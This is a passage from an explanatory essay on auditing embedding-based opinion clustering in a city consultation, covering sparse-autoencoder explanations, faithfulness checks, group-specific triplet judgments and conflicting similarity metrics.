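| Clean air | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Support in the first, opposition in the second | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.045 |
| Not captured by any feature | | | 0.045 |
| Total | | | 0.85 |

The score is high because the topics match, and the opposite stances hardly lower it. But the part of the score that the features don't capture is as large as the effect of stance, so an auditor couldn't tell from the table whether stance matters slightly more or less than it suggests.

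### How far to trust the explanations

The unexplained part is substantial in practice. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of 8.8 million passages and half a million search queries. With about 32 active features per text, the reconstructed embeddings missed 19% of the variation in the originals, and search rankings made from them correlated with the original rankings at 0.93. With about 128 active features, the reconstructions missed 11% and the correlation was 0.96.

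Using more active features reproduced the embedding better but made each feature harder for people to interpret. Park and colleagues gave a language model nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that didn't. The model picked out the odd one 86% of the time with 32 active features and 76% of the time with 128.

Using the descriptions of these features, people identified the right passage among ten 94% of the time and predicted which of two passages the search model would rank higher 90% to 94% of the time. However, the nine wrong passages were random, so knowing the topic would usually have been enough to pick the right one. People could identify a passage from a description that mentions congestion charges and clean air but not which side the writer is on.

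*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) represents each text by which of about 61,000 labelled features it activates in a large Llama model. Users can then cluster texts by the features they care about. Similarity is the number of features two texts share divided by the number that either has. The two comments about the congestion charge share two of four features, so their similarity is 0.5. If the user keeps only the features for support and opposition, the similarity falls to 0.

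In one test, Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with artificial patterns, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their method recovered the patterns. A language model asked to find correlations was unreliable, and its results depended on the order of the texts. An outsider can use the method on any texts without access to the system under audit. But the results then show how Llama represents the comments, and the audited embedding model may represent them differently. The method may also miss features that matter for an audit, because the company that supplied the autoencoder had removed many harmful features.

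Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) show in *Prediction is not Explanation* that successfully predicting human-chosen features from an embedding doesn't prove that the embedding contains them. On one dataset, the standard method predicted human ratings of properties such as brightness with a rank correlation of 0.74. When they replaced the ratings with the difference in length between the word and the name of the property, the correlation was still 0.71. On another dataset, they replaced true categories with random ones, so that a raven might be labelled a fruit or a building, and the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23.

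These results concern mappings to features that people listed in advance, but the remedy also applies to sparse autoencoders. An auditor should run the same explanation method on nonsense features and trust the explanation only if the real features do clearly better. Opitz and colleagues say that no current method is guaranteed to be faithful and recommend treating each as a separate piece of evidence.

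### Comparing the system's version of a person with their own

An explanation can be faithful and still leave out what the person considers important. *Representation Fidelity* (Elstner and Potthast, 2026) compares the data a system uses about a person with a description that the person writes for the same decision. Its example is a bank that asks how long applicants have been in their current job. The answer may predict repayment for most people, but using it may still be unfair to someone who has just changed jobs.

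A description can fail to match the record by adding something the record lacks, omitting something it contains, or contradicting it. In a worked example, the record shows that the applicant has been in their job for less than a year and has an overdrawn account. The letter adds that the job is a civil-service post on probation, and that the account is overdrawn by 175 marks after fees for a language course. Annotators count the additions and the more specific details, which gives 25 here. Despite the measure's name, a higher count means a less faithful record.

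The count has no threshold for a good result, and people who write longer letters will tend to get higher counts. The evidence is also preliminary. Language models wrote all 30,000 letters in the dataset from the records of 1,000 real applicants, so the additions are invented and aren't evidence of what real applicants would want a bank to know. Two experts annotated 47 of the letters. Their agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.77 when overlapping passages counted as a match and 0.34 when the passages had to be identical. The best automatic substitute, a distance between word embeddings, correlated with their counts at 0.48. Elstner and Potthast didn't test whether the missing information would have changed a decision.

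People can't read an embedding, but comparing their own views with a summary of their cluster could help them contest it. An organiser could show participants the summary, ask them to describe their own position, and look for what the summary omits or contradicts.

### An audit of an opinion-grouping system

Suppose a city asks residents about a congestion charge, embeds their comments, clusters the embeddings and publishes a summary of each cluster. An audit should start by identifying the decision that depends on similarity, which here is whether one summary can represent two people. That calls for a narrower question than whether two comments are similar, such as "Would the writer of comment A rather accept a summary written for comment B or one written for comment C?"

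They would ask these triplet questions of every group that the charge affects, such as shopkeepers, disabled drivers and people who work nights. Each group should give about the same number of answers, whatever its size, and answer some questions twice to show how consistent its members are. The measured agreement between a group and the model is accurate to within about 5 percentage points with 400 independent answers, and about 10 points with 100.

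The next step is to compare the model with each group separately. In the invented results below, 90% of the answers come from other residents, as they might in an ordinary survey.

| Group | Model matches the group's answers | Members match one another |
|---|---|---|
| Other residents | 80% | 82% |
| Night-shift workers | 55% | 80% |

The model matches 77.5% of the answers overall, but it does little better than guessing for the night-shift workers, who mostly agree among themselves. If they had matched one another only 55% of the time, they would have had no clear shared view for the model to miss.

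The auditors then look for an explanation of the disagreements, using word attributions if they have the model's weights, or features if they have enough embeddings. They test the explanation by changing one thing in a comment at a time. They can reword the comment or reverse its stance, as in Blair and colleagues' hard triplets, and then change only a name or the dialect. The people who hold the opinion, not a language model, should confirm that each rewrite has the intended meaning.

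Finally, the auditors check whether any of this affects the published summaries. Changing one comment among thousands would rarely alter a summary, so they should reword all of one group's comments at once, for example into the majority's vocabulary, and rerun the whole system. Many clustering methods start from random points and give slightly different groups each time, so the auditors should also run the original comments several times for comparison. If the night-shift workers get their own summary in nine of ten runs with the original wording but only two of ten with the new wording, the system is responding to their vocabulary rather than their opinion.

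| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Name the decision | Common in fairness research, a proposal here |
| Collect triplet judgments from each affected group | Tested with animals and politicians, but not with opinions from affected groups |
| Compare the model with each group | Tested for participants as a whole; comparing affected groups is a proposal |
| Explain the disagreements | Tested on search results and labelled texts, not on disputed groupings |
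| Change one feature at a time | Tested for names, negation and wording |
| Check whether outcomes change | Tested for retrained embeddings; rewording a whole group's comments is a proposal |

Nobody seems to have run the whole sequence on a real consultation. Anyone who does should withhold some of the judgments from the developer, who could otherwise correct only the tested cases and leave the rest of the geometry as it was, much as removing the gender direction did.

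### Who could contest the result

An individual participant can say that a summary misrepresents them, and the organisers can then move their comment or correct the summary. But one person can't tell whether the system makes the same mistake with everyone who works nights. A union or residents' association could find out by pooling its members' judgments and running the audit itself. It would need the clustering code, the exact version of the embedding model, and the comments with identifying details removed. If the model can't be downloaded, it may still be able to buy similarity scores or embeddings for its own test sentences, but only the developer, or a regulator with the power to demand access, could trace a score through the weights.

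Contesting the similarity also requires someone who has to respond. The organisers of a consultation can switch to another embedding model, fit a new metric to the judgments or have staff read the disputed comments, but they usually can't retrain the model. The developer can retrain it but may never hear about the complaint.

The people who supply the judgments have interests too. A group that wants its own summary has a reason to insist that its comments are unlike anyone else's. The auditors can check such claims against how the group's members vote on other participants' statements. If they endorse another group's statements almost as often as their own, their case for a separate summary is weak.

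### When one metric can't satisfy two groups

Suppose comment A asks to exempt nurses who work nights from the charge, B asks to exempt disabled drivers, and C asks to scrap the charge. Disabled drivers might judge A closer to B, because both accept the charge with exceptions. Night-shift workers might judge A closer to C, because either would let them drive to work for free. No single metric can match both groups' judgments, and one fitted to all the answers will tend to match the group that gave more of them.

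The auditors should first check that the conflict is real. They can fit one metric to both groups' judgments and a separate metric to each group's, then see which approach better predicts new answers. If the separate metrics do no better, the apparent conflict may be noise. Asking a narrower question may also resolve the conflict. Both groups might agree that A and B belong together in a summary of requested exemptions, and that A and C belong together in a summary of who would pay less.

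If the conflict remains, the system can use separate metrics wherever each person gets their own result, as in a search. A shared summary needs a single metric. One cautious rule would use the larger of the two groups' distances for each pair of comments, so that comments are summarized together only if both groups consider them close. In individual fairness, the cautious choice would be the smaller distance, because underestimating a distance is safe there, but doing so in a summary merges the views of people who disagree.

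However, the cautious rule produces more and smaller clusters, so a minority could again be split into groups too small to get a summary. The organisers could instead draft summaries from both groups' versions of the clusters and let all participants vote on which ones represent their views. A minority could then secure a summary through these votes, even if the embedding had scattered its comments.
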